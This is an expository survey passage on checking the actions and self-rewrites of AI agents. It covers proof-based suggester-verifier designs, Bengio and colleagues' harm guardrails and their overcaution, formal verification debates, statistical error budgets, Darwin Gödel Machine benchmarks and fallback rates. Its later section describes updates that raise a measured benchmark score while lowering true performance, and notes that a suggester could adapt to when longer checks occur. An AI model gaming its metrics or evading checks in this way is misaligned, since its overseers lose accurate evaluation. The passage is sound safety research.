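The telephone proof compares averages over all possible reliabilities. A more cautious designer could require the inequality to hold for each reliability separately. The telephone would then fail the requirement no matter how long the logbook grew, because even a line that works 60% of the time can produce 20 successes in a row, about once in 27,000 tries.

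An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the fallback action has an expected utility of 0.5 in every model the designers consider possible. The suggester proposes an action that yields 0.9 in models with a total probability of 0.95 and 0.4 in the rest. Its expected utility is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875.

The action easily passes if the target theorem is about expected utility under this prior, but fails if the theorem must hold in every model, because in some models the action yields 0.4 and the fallback yields 0.5. The cautious agent therefore takes the fallback and gives up 0.375 in expectation.

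Some actions pass either way, such as sending the warning by both radio and satellite, which was at least as good as using the radio alone for every possible value of the two reliabilities. An action like this passes under any prior, because an average of differences can't be negative if none of the differences is. But a single model in which every departure from the default does harm is enough to block everything the suggester might propose except the default, which leaves the agent with zero optimization power, however good its search is.

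The designers could also require a proof that covers a range of priors. If the bad models have total probability *w*, the action's expected utility is 0.9 − 0.5*w*, which is at least 0.5 as long as *w* is no more than 0.8. The action would therefore still be worth taking if *w* were sixteen times the designers' figure of 5%. With a theorem covering every *w* up to 0.5, the designers could permit this action without relying on the exact prior.

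Other cases leave much less room for error. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.99, and a proposal is worth 0.999 in most models but 0 in the rest, where it causes a disaster. If the agent's prior gives the bad models a probability of 0.1%, the proposal is worth 0.998 and passes. If the justified probability is 5%, the proposal is really worth 0.949, and the agent has accepted a bad gamble because of a valid proof. The expected loss from the unjustified prior is about five times the gain the agent could have expected if the prior had been justified.

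A powerful suggester makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the world model badly overrates one action in a million. A sample of 1,000 candidates will probably include none of these actions, but a sample of a billion will include about 1,000, and they will tend to rank highest because the model overrates them. The verifier will accept them because their proofs are valid. Requiring the theorem to hold in every model helps only if at least one of the models evaluates these actions correctly.

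### Keeping only the plausible models

A compromise is to ignore models that fit the data badly and be cautious about the rest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out a rule of this kind for a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. They call the models theories, and the rule works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by their current probability, given the data so far.
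2. Go down the list and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the running total, counting itself.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any kept theory assigns to the action, and reject the action if this exceeds a limit.

Because the true theory generates the data, the chance that its probability ever drops below *δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*. So if *α* is smaller than *δ* times that starting value, the true theory stays on the list permanently with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. As long as it is on the list, the highest estimate from any theory on the list is at least the true probability of harm.

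Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had up to ten features that the agent could see, and a hidden list determined which features were rewarded. An arm's average reward was the number of rewarded features it had, and each pull added random noise. If a single reward exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The limit was close to the typical average reward of the best arm, so that arm was also the most dangerous and would explode on roughly half its pulls. Episodes lasted up to 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

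There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. Keeping the true one with 95% certainty requires an *α* below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000, so the guardrail must consider even theories that the data have made very improbable. With *α* near zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions. Explosions were rare, but rewards were low. Bengio and colleagues don't report what share of the blocked actions would have been safe. They say the estimates tended to overstate the harm, so the guardrail kept blocking actions even when they raised the permitted risk.

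With *α* near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged the harm over all theories. The simpler guardrail prevented all explosions when the permitted risk was low, but often failed when the permitted risk was higher. A limit of 10% per pull still allows a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 pulls.

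Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and nobody had bounded how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

The rule also requires the true theory to have some probability at the start, which was easy to arrange in the slot machine example. In another example, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any starting probability are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The probabilities swing back and forth forever, and the learner becomes almost certain of one false theory or the other infinitely often.

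*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later guardrail, in which a trained predictor estimates how much an action would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with abstaining. If the increase is above a limit, the system returns no prediction, which can trigger a fallback policy. The comparison with abstaining resembles the target theorem's comparison with the default. It also avoids one kind of overcaution, since a harm that is likely whatever the system does won't block every action.

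Bengio and colleagues' main theorem is that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. But "underestimates" here is relative to the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the training data, not to what is true. They say that their theorems don't show whether the data contain enough information to recognise the real hazards.

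### How precise can a world model be?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro are optimistic about writing the axioms. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they hold that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They want even inscrutable AI systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend, which applies the suggester-verifier pattern to a society's infrastructure. Secure hardware would check a proof before a drone could fly or a DNA synthesis machine could make a strand. They argue that malicious AI systems will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities of any system that has no proof of safety.

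Andrew Dickson, a critic of such plans, replies that proofs of this kind need complete rules, detailed data and known initial conditions, and that we have none of them. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. To prove that a new strand of DNA is harmless, you would need rules for what it might do in any cell, together with the state of every body it might enter.

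Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even with a proof that a system is safe according to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds says "you've just moved it around a bit" rather than solved the problem, and that it might be better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several, but estimates that the DNA proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

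Omohundro replies to Dickson that the fundamental laws behind everyday events are already known. Particle physics and general relativity together cover everything at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers also have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, along with design rules for safe systems. Omohundro adds that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design new ones with verification in mind.

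Known physical laws alone don't let us prove much about the physical world, because they don't supply the initial conditions and nobody can calculate a living cell's behavior from its particles. Chemists and engineers instead fit higher-level models to measurements, and those models work well within the range that people have tested. A proof that starts from such a model is subject to the same errors and limited to the same range.

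It is better to design systems so that they can be verified. The builders of a dam could fit a steel stop that keeps the gates from opening more than halfway. A proof that the valley won't flood could then depend on the strength of the stop and the flow through a half-open gate, and on almost nothing about the control software. This works because people chose the parts and can measure them. It works less well when a system affects things that weren't designed to be verified. Proving that a program never opens two gates at once requires a model of the program and the gates, but proving that a message it sends does no harm requires a model of every computer that might receive the message, including bugs that nobody has discovered.

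Unknowns cancel when the proposal and the default share them. In the DNA case, if the default is to make nothing, everything unknown about the strand affects only the proposal, so it doesn't cancel. The suggester could easily prove that the strand matches no sequence on a list of known pathogens. But the target theorem is about harm, so the designers would also need an axiom that unlisted strands are safe, which the critics doubt.

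### Controllers that come with proofs

When people can write down the equations for a physical system, it can be possible to prove how it will behave despite uncertainty. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X, a proof checker for software that controls physical processes. Their five problems were a train with air brakes, a reactor's coolant system, a chemical reaction, an oscillator, and a forest with predators and prey. The researchers treated each problem as a game against an adversary who controls whatever is uncertain, such as how long the controller must wait before it can act again. The theorems therefore cover every behaviour the model allows.

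GPT-5 found proofs for all five problems, for about $6 to $16 per problem across eight runs. One person had taken three days to prove the coolant problem by hand. When GPT-5 also had to work out the control policy, with a $10 limit, it succeeded on four of the five and failed on the coolant system.

In the forest problem, a department has to keep both populations above a minimum. It can add animals at unpredictable intervals but can't remove any. With *x* prey and *y* predators, the model is

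x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy,

where x′ and y′ are the rates of change. If *x* = *g*/*d* and *y* = *a*/*b*, both rates are zero, so the populations stay where they are however long the wait. The policy is to add enough animals to reach those numbers. It works for all positive values of *a*, *b*, *d* and *g*, provided that neither population starts above its target and neither target is below the minimum.

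This theorem shows that for each set of values, some number of animals works, but an uncertain agent needs a stronger result. The department needs a single number that works for every set of values it can't rule out. If its estimate of *g*/*d* is wrong, the populations will rise and fall in cycles and could drop below the minimum. Kabra and colleagues' proof removes the uncertainty about how long the wait will be, but the controller still needs the values of the four constants.

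Some proofs leave room for errors in the model. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a control policy and a *certificate*, a formula that shows the policy is safe or stable. Automatic solvers and Lean then check the conditions the certificate must meet. In one example, the system's state is a point (x₁, x₂) that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed the circle of radius 1 around the origin as a boundary the point would not cross. The Lean proof shows that, under the proposed policy, 1 − x₁² − x₂² grows at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The point therefore moves inwards whenever it reaches the circle, and so never enters the forbidden disc, which lies entirely outside.

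The 0.3 is a safety margin. Suppose the real system has an extra push of size *w* that the equations leave out. On the circle, the push can reduce the growth rate by at most 2*w*, so the point still moves inwards as long as *w* is less than 0.15. The same fence works in every model whose velocities on the circle differ from the assumed ones by less than 0.15. An engineer then only needs evidence that the equations are accurate to within 0.15, which is much easier to get than evidence that they are exact. Hatfield-Dodds is correct that the problem has moved to the model, but in a case like this it has also become smaller. Nobody knows how to calculate a similar margin for a new strand of DNA.

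Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 benchmark systems, allowing up to 40 minutes for each. For 63 of them, a single proposal without feedback was enough. They also rechecked results from earlier methods, some of which had relaxed the conditions, for example by leaving out a small region around the origin. Together, those methods had verified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle, but only 11 of the 19 results held under the exact conditions.

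These numbers don't measure how much performance is lost by requiring proofs, because Cao and colleagues looked for any policy with a valid certificate and did not try to find the best one or the largest safe region. They also worked only with equations, which they took or adapted from the research literature or constructed themselves, so they didn't have to check whether the equations fit a real machine.

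The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to address that question by using AI in real physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that part of the programme will now focus mainly on cybersecurity. The change followed an earlier decision to put more effort into mathematical tools, which ARIA (2025) attributes to unexpectedly fast progress in frontier AI. The change is therefore not evidence that physical guarantees had failed, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still includes the question of how to expand the types of systems that people can model formally. But much of the programme's evidence will now come from software, where the model is easiest to write.

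## How much power returns if the agent asks for less than a proof of improvement?

Designers who find the demand for proofs too strict can require the agent to prove something weaker than improvement, or let it support a claim of improvement with statistical evidence instead of a proof.

### Proving "no worse" instead of "better"

Under Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, the agent has to prove only that a rewrite is no worse than carrying on. This lets in exact ties, but also actions that are much better than the default even though nobody can prove that they are better. One example is the plan to send the storm warning by satellite as well as radio. The earlier proof that this is no worse than radio alone used no facts about how reliable either channel is. To prove that it is better, the suggester needs axioms implying that the radio sometimes fails while the satellite works. Without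 them, the station can prove only that the plan is no worse, but it still gains a lot if the satellite works nine times in ten.

The weaker theorem no longer guarantees progress. An agent could accept a thousand changes and be no better off, or switch endlessly between two equally good programs. A utility function that decreases with the time each switch takes would prevent the endless switching, because switching between equally good programs would then lower utility. Losses still can't build up, because each new program is provably at least as good as the one before.

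Fallenstein and Soares use "≥" in their target theorem, so a suggester-verifier agent already has this benefit. Designers can't weaken the theorem much further without dropping the comparison of utilities.

### Proving one property and leaving the choice to the suggester

The designers could instead require a proof of one property, such as "the valley doesn't flood", and let the suggester choose freely among the actions that have it.

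In Amin's self-modifying language, the interpreter (the program that runs other programs) stores the rule for applying a function to its arguments as ordinary data, so a running program can replace it. The new rule doesn't have to be proved better, but it needs a Lean proof that it is a *conservative extension*, meaning roughly that it adds behaviour without changing what was there. A rule that makes "(2 3 4)" a multiplication passes, but a wrapper that doubles every result fails because it changes existing behaviour.

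The theorem doesn't show that the new behaviour is useful. A rule that made "(2 3 4)" return 0 would preserve the old behaviour just as well. The requirement also blocks some improvements. Fixing a bug in the original interpreter would change an existing result, so the checker would reject the fix, whereas a "no worse" theorem could allow it. Preserving old behaviour is therefore not simply a weaker requirement than improvement, though it is often easier to prove.

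A series of conservative extensions is itself a conservative extension of the original, so the old programs keep working after any number of accepted changes. Amin also lets programs change the checker's criterion, subject to another checker one level up. Whether old behaviour is preserved then depends on which changes the higher checker accepts.

An agent that asks for less can regain a lot of search power. In the earlier invented example, with proofs scattered at random among the candidates and 1,024 draws, the agent scores about 1 bit if 1 candidate in 1,024 has a proof of improvement, but 9 bits if half of them have a proof of the required property. However, those bits measure success by whatever ranking the suggester uses. A proof of "no worse" protects the user even if the suggester has bad aims, while a proof of one property protects only that property. A suggester with other aims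 could propose a schedule for the dam that never floods the valley but leaves the town without water in August. Dropping the comparison therefore makes sense only if the designers trust the suggester's judgement of what is useful, or can check it in another way, as researchers did when they measured or estimated the speed of optimized code.

### Testing a new policy on old records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an early system that accepts new policies, or rules for choosing actions, on statistical evidence. The user sets a minimum performance and a confidence level, such as 95%. If the evidence shows at that confidence level that a new policy meets the minimum, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use, much as a suggester-verifier agent uses its fallback.

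The evidence comes from records made under earlier policies, so nobody has to try the new policy first. Suppose the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time. In a one-step problem, each recorded outcome of that action counts five times. This can't work for an action the old policy never took, because the records contain no outcomes for it.

Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the records to search for a policy and reserve the rest for a single test of the policy the search selects. If they tested two policies on all the records and accepted either one that passed, the chance of a wrong acceptance could double. On Mountain Car, a standard problem about driving an underpowered car up a hill, their strictest method found a safe improvement with 900 recorded runs, or 400 with an added guard against overfitting. The rate of wrong acceptances stayed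 below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%.

That 5% applies to each round separately. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) bounds the probability of an error in any of *k* rounds at *k* times the probability for one round. At 5% per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Researchers still use the approach. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) applies it to teams of agents and fixes every candidate update before drawing the runs that test it. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a language model writes rules for managing stock, and the system promotes only those that pass a confidence test. If no rule the model can write would pass, the theory guarantees only that the fallback is safe.

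### An error budget for every change the agent will ever make

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set one error budget for the agent's whole lifetime. With a total budget of 5%, attempt number *k* can get the share

α_k = 0.05/(k(k + 1)).

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts the agent makes. If each attempt's chance of accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most its share, the chance that the agent *ever* accepts one is at most 5%.

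Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The suggester picks a candidate, using any data it likes except the data reserved for testing.
2. The agent freezes the candidate, the current program, the score and the test.
3. It reserves the attempt's share of the error budget.
4. It draws fresh trials. Each trial runs both programs on the same randomly chosen task and records the candidate's score minus the current program's, a number between −1 and 1.
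5. If the candidate passes, it becomes the current program. If it fails, the share is still spent.

The agent must not be able to rewrite the test, the data or the record of the budget, and the scoring rule must stay the same throughout. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly requires that any change to the prompts, code or tools around a fixed language model raise the expected reward on users' tasks.

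In the simplest version, the number of trials *n* is fixed in advance, and the candidate passes if

average difference − √(2 log(1/α)/n) > 0,

where log is the natural logarithm. The square root is a margin for luck. A candidate that is no better than the current program beats that margin with probability at most α.

To find out how many trials this takes, let *μ* be the candidate's true advantage. With probability at least 1 − β, the observed average is no lower than μ − √(2 log(1/β)/n). The candidate passes if even this low value exceeds the margin, which happens when

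n > (2/μ²) × (√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))².

For an error level α of 0.05 and an 80% chance of accepting a real improvement (a *power* of 0.8, so β is 0.2), the right-hand side is about 18/μ². If the candidate solves ten more tasks in every hundred, μ is 0.1 and 1,800 trials are enough. If it solves one more in every hundred, the number rises a hundredfold, to 180,000.

Asking for less than a proof could let the weather station's agent choose the old telephone line, which was a good choice but had no proof. The line works 99% of the time and the radio 70%, so *μ* is 0.29 and about 214 test messages over both channels would be enough. The agent needs no axiom about the line's reliability, but the tests have to resemble real use, including storms.

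Other actions, such as opening a dam's floodgates, don't allow such tests. Rare disasters are also hard to detect, since detecting a difference of one in a million would take about 18 trillion trials by the same formula. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't bound catastrophic losses. It concerns the average score, so a change that almost always does slightly better can pass even if it occasionally does terribly.

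### Why "no worse" is harder to guarantee with statistics

A proof can easily show that a change does no harm, but a finite number of trials can't distinguish a change with no effect from one that does slight harm. To accept harmless changes routinely, the designers have to tolerate a small loss, such as 0.01. Wu and colleagues warn that these losses can accumulate. Twenty such changes could add up to a loss of 0.2, even if every test is correct.

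*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) shows that the total loss depends on which version the verifier compares each change with. Hamm and Zhang score a system on several categories of task and allow each category a small loss. If the verifier compares each new version with the current one, these losses can add up over a run. If it always compares with the starting version, no category can fall below its starting score by more than the tolerance plus a limited estimation error. In their simulations with certified margins, comparing with the current version let a category fall by as much as 0.50, while comparing with the starting version kept losses within the bound. This is a good reason to compare each change with a fixed default.

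Checking categories separately also helps, because an average can hide a serious loss. In one experiment, a language model repeatedly revised a prompt. One accepted revision raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.61 while the score on simple geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

### What certification gained and cost in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a program that estimates areas under curves by dividing them into intervals. Each proposal changes the number of intervals, and the score is the share of 36 problems solved to within 0.001. The researchers ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times, with 40 rounds of proposals per run. Screening alone accepts any proposal that looks better on eight trials. The other two rules that accept proposals screen first and then run a proper test.

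| Acceptance rule | Final score | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 75.82% | 76.50% | 320 |
| A separate 5% test for each proposal | 77.68% | 0% | 2,634 |
| Tests with a lifetime error budget | 77.66% | 0% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 47.22% | 0% | 0 |

An agent that rejected every change stayed at 47.22%. The agent with a lifetime budget ended about 30 points higher, slightly ahead of screening alone, but used almost nine times as many evaluations. Under a stricter accuracy requirement of 0.0001, screening made no wrong acceptances. All three rules that could accept changes then ended at 60.96%, so the 700 extra evaluations did not improve the result.

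The lifetime budget did worse when the available improvements were smaller. Each simulated run included about 18 proposals that would have helped. When the largest available gain was 0.25, the agent accepted 5.0 of them on average, compared with 5.4 for separate 5% tests. When the largest gain was 0.10, it accepted only 0.3, compared with 1.3, and its final utility was about a quarter as high.

In exchange for the useful changes it gave up, the agent in these simulations wrongly accepted changes in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs instead of 3.35% to 3.95%. But at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs where the only mistakes were accepting changes with no effect, which aren't mistakes under the "at least as good" standard.

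Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier. The first proposal was a version trained further at a lower learning rate. In 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images, the new version alone was right 3,941 times and the old version alone 954 times, so the proposal passed. The second proposal had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development, but it failed because the new version alone was right 401 times and the old version alone 405 times. On a separate set of images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added only 0.04 points.

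Hamm and Zhang compared a certified rule with the same rule using exact scores, in simulations where some changes help one category and hurt another. With 1,200 test items per category for every decision, the certified rule achieved 42% of the possible gain. With 20,000 items, it achieved 86%. When changes that helped one category more often hurt another, the figures were 14% and 77%.

Much of this loss comes from the worst-case mathematics behind the guarantee. The certified margins were 10 to 20 standard errors wide, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With a margin of two standard errors and 1,200 items, the gain was within 0.02 of the gain with exact scores. In these simulations, an agent that can tolerate occasional mistakes therefore recovers nearly all of the lost improvement but loses the formal guarantee.

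### Why the acceptances can run out

As each attempt's share of the error budget shrinks, a fixed number of trials becomes less adequate. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a candidate with an advantage of 0.10 from at most 512 trials. That chance is 28.7% for a separate test at the 5% level. With a lifetime error budget, it falls from 23.6% on the first attempt to 4.6% on the tenth and 1.0% on the fortieth.

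Part of the problem is the test, which works like gambling. The verifier starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets a fifth of its total on the candidate in every trial. If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. The candidate passes if the total is at least 1/α at a scheduled check. That threshold is 20 units at the 5% level and 2,200 on the tenth attempt. With an advantage of 0.10, the verifier wins 55% of its bets. Betting a fifth of the total each time is too aggressive for such a small edge, so the money tends to shrink. Even the best possible test, given 512 trials, would have at most a 14.6% chance of accepting this candidate at the tenth attempt's error level.

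The agent will eventually stop accepting changes if the shares of the error budget have a finite sum and there is a fixed limit *C* on how strongly the evidence from one attempt can favour a real improvement over a change with no effect. Suppose a change with no effect passes attempt *k* with probability at most α_k. A real improvement then passes with probability at most *C* × α_k. The expected number of acceptances over all attempts is therefore at most *C* times the total budget. Because this is finite, the probability of infinitely many acceptances is zero.

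For 512 trials that each favour one program or the other, *C* is 2^512. With a 5% budget, the bound on acceptances is more than 10^152, which is too large to predict when a real agent would stop. The argument also fails if the agent can keep collecting more evidence. By the sample-size formula, the number of trials needed for a candidate with an advantage of 0.1 rises modestly, from about 2,000 on the first attempt to 3,300 on the tenth and 4,500 on the hundredth.

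Shrinking improvements are a more serious limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent can make at most ten improvements of 0.1, so to keep improving it must eventually make smaller gains. Each time the gains halve, the number of trials needed to detect them roughly quadruples. A statistical verifier can therefore recover big improvements with few trials, but it needs many more when the agent is already good.

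### Benchmark scores instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped both the proof and the confidence test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is a coding agent that uses a fixed language model to rewrite its own code. They argue that even a change that looks obviously useful, such as an extra testing tool, can confuse the agent, depending on the model and the task. So they score each new version on coding tasks.

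After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having practised on it, so its improvements were probably not specific to SWE-bench.

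The system keeps every version that can still edit code, even one that doesn't beat its parent, and usually builds on the better ones. Scores dipped twice along the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent. A verifier that allowed the search to build only on proven improvements would have cut that line off.

A suggester-verifier agent can avoid this loss by applying its standard only to the versions it puts to use. The suggester can keep weaker designs in a private, isolated archive and submit the best descendant when it is ready. Certification then also takes far fewer trials, because larger gains are easier to confirm. By the 18/μ² rule, confirming a gain of 30 percentage points takes about 200 paired trials, while confirming a gain of 2 points takes about 45,000. The trials would need fresh tasks, because scores on tasks that guided the search are likely to be too high. Submitting one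 large improvement instead of fifteen small ones also uses one share of the error budget instead of fifteen.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of several newer systems that build on this work, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original comparison, which also accounted for future rewrites. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The real system has to estimate the measure, but it ran 2.38 to 6.86 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

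*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces its changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a later system scored 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, but it used a different language model, so the score isn't due to the method alone. The same paper mentions AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This restores some of the protection of a separate test.

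In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The objective stays fixed within each period but can change between periods, so the system can work on tasks such as writing papers, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. But Wu and colleagues' guarantee assumes one score throughout, so it wouldn't carry over from one period to the next.

### When every accepted step makes the agent worse

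Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that improves only its benchmark score could become less safe or less robust with each generation. Moser and colleagues construct a simple case (Proposition 2) in which every step does harm, even without a hostile suggester and with a verifier that makes no mistakes about the score it measures.

Suppose there are ten tasks and a time limit. The first program solves all ten but always takes too long, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update solves task 1 immediately but gets task 10 wrong. The measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. The next update speeds up task 2 and breaks task 9, and so on. Each update raises the measured score and lowers the true score, until both are 5 after five updates.

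Stronger evidence doesn't help, because the measured score really rises each time. The suggester could prove this, and the updates would pass any sound statistical test given enough trials. Comparing with the starting program doesn't help either, since 5 is more than 0.

A longer time limit would expose the damage. Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how much harm could build up between these longer checks if the suggester adapts to when they occur.

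Requiring a theorem like Amin's would stop the decline at the first update. The suggester would have to prove that the new program gives every answer the old one gives, however long the old one takes. It could still speed up task 1, but it couldn't break task 10.

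## How often does the fallback end up acting?

Every standard discussed so far leads to some rejections, and after each rejection the agent takes the default action. If *f* is the *fallback rate*, the share of decisions in which the fallback policy acts, then

average value = (1 − f) × value of accepted actions + f × value of the fallback.

Suppose accepted actions are worth 0.9 on average, the fallback is worth 0.2, and the fallback rate *f* is 0.7. The agent then averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Making every accepted action perfect would raise this only to 0.44, while halving the fallback rate would raise it to 0.655. High rates can easily arise. When one candidate in 1,024 had a proof, *f* was already 0.37.

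An agent can have a high fallback rate and still lose little by demanding proofs, because the rejected proposals may be bad. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the language model GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and an exact validator checked each plan. Only 40 of the first 100 plans were valid. A system that fell back on the other 60 would have had a fallback rate of 60% without rejecting any valid plans. After GPT-4 revised the rejected plans using the validator's feedback, 88 were valid, which would cut the rate to 12%. A low fallback rate is a good sign only if the verifier is sound. When GPT-4 judged 100 plans itself, it rejected only 8, but 38 of the 92 it accepted were invalid.

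### A better fallback raises the bar

With a better fallback, less value is lost each time a proposal is rejected, but the target theorem is also harder to prove. In an invented example, the suggester's proposals have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its estimates are crude, so it finds a proof only if a proposal's value exceeds the fallback's by at least 0.3.

| Value of the fallback | Fallback rate | Agent's average value | Average with a perfect judge |
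|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.475 | 0.520 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.535 | 0.580 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.635 | 0.680 |

The fallback rate triples from the top row to the bottom, yet the agent does better, and the loss from demanding proofs stays at 0.045. The agent misses out only on proposals that beat the fallback by less than 0.3, which come up in 30% of decisions and would have gained 0.15 on average. A perfect judge would also have chosen the additional fallback actions in the lower rows.

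A better fallback can leave the agent worse off. Suppose every proposal is worth 0.55. If the fallback is worth 0.2, the proposals beat it by 0.35, which is enough to pass, and the agent gets 0.55 each time. If the designers improve the fallback to 0.3, the margin shrinks to 0.25, nothing passes, and the agent gets 0.3. They could avoid this by making the new fallback the default action but requiring proofs only against the old one. The guarantee would then be no better than before, and an untrusted suggester could replace a default worth 0.3 with an action worth 0.2.

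In a decision that comes up repeatedly, the agent can adopt each accepted improvement as its new fallback, which raises the bar every time. Once the fallback in the example is worth more than 0.7, no proposal can beat it by 0.3, and the fallback acts in every decision from then on. That agent has a fallback rate of 100% and still earns more than any agent in the table. It has only lost the chance of further improvement. (Under a fixed error budget, by contrast, acceptances can dry up while there is still plenty of room to improve.)

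### A machine whose fallback is itself

The bar is highest for a Gödel machine, whose fallback is to remain the same machine and keep searching. Fallenstein and Soares argue that such a machine can't prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback:

1. The machine's theory can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't rule out that its axioms contradict each other.
2. If they do, the unchanged machine might later accept anything its searcher proposes.
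3. The searcher might happen to propose an optimal action, with a proof that exploits the contradiction.
4. No action is strictly better than an optimal one, so the machine can't prove that acting now is better than waiting.

The possibility that the machine is broken therefore counts in favour of leaving it alone. Schmidhuber's relaxed "no worse" theorem helps less than it might seem to. A provably optimal action would pass, but an excellent one could fail because the unchanged machine might do better.

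There seems to be an exception when waiting provably causes a loss that even a perfect later action couldn't make up. If the last bus to the shops leaves now, even a flawless plan found a minute later will be too late to get dinner, and the agent can prove this without any assumption about consistency. Otherwise, the simplest solution is a fallback that doesn't search for proofs, such as "do nothing".

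In another of Fallenstein and Soares's examples, the fallback achieves the agent's goal. The agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing and face the same choice again. Suppose it has an axiom that lets it trust whatever its future self proves. It can then reason that waiting is fine, because next time it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't complete this argument. It has no proof that waiting is good enough, so it takes its fallback action, which is to press the button.

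The same lack of trust blocks many useful rewrites. An agent can avoid this problem for a while by giving each successor a slightly weaker theory. If it starts seven theories above the weakest, it can justify seven rewrites this way, and after that it needs some other argument or has to use its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares also sketch a version that never runs out of theories, for agents that discount future utility and can calculate it step by step.

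### Fallback rates in robot control

Engineers have measured how often a trusted default takes over in robot control. In *model predictive shielding*, a learned policy, usually a neural network, proposes actions, and a simpler backup policy overrides it when necessary. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced the method for robots whose motion people can model exactly. At each step, a program called the shield does the following:

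1. It calculates the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to *N* steps, to see whether the robot safely reaches a region where the backup can protect it indefinitely.
3. If so, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup acts for one step, and the learned policy gets another chance at the next.

The robot starts in that protected region, and every step leaves the backup able to recover, so the robot stays safe. If the simulation runs out of time, the shield can treat the proposal as unsafe, just as a suggester-verifier agent falls back when a proof is unfinished. Samani and Atkeson point out that this kind of monitor must switch early enough for the fallback to prevent the harm, so it must sometimes reject actions that are not yet dangerous in themselves.

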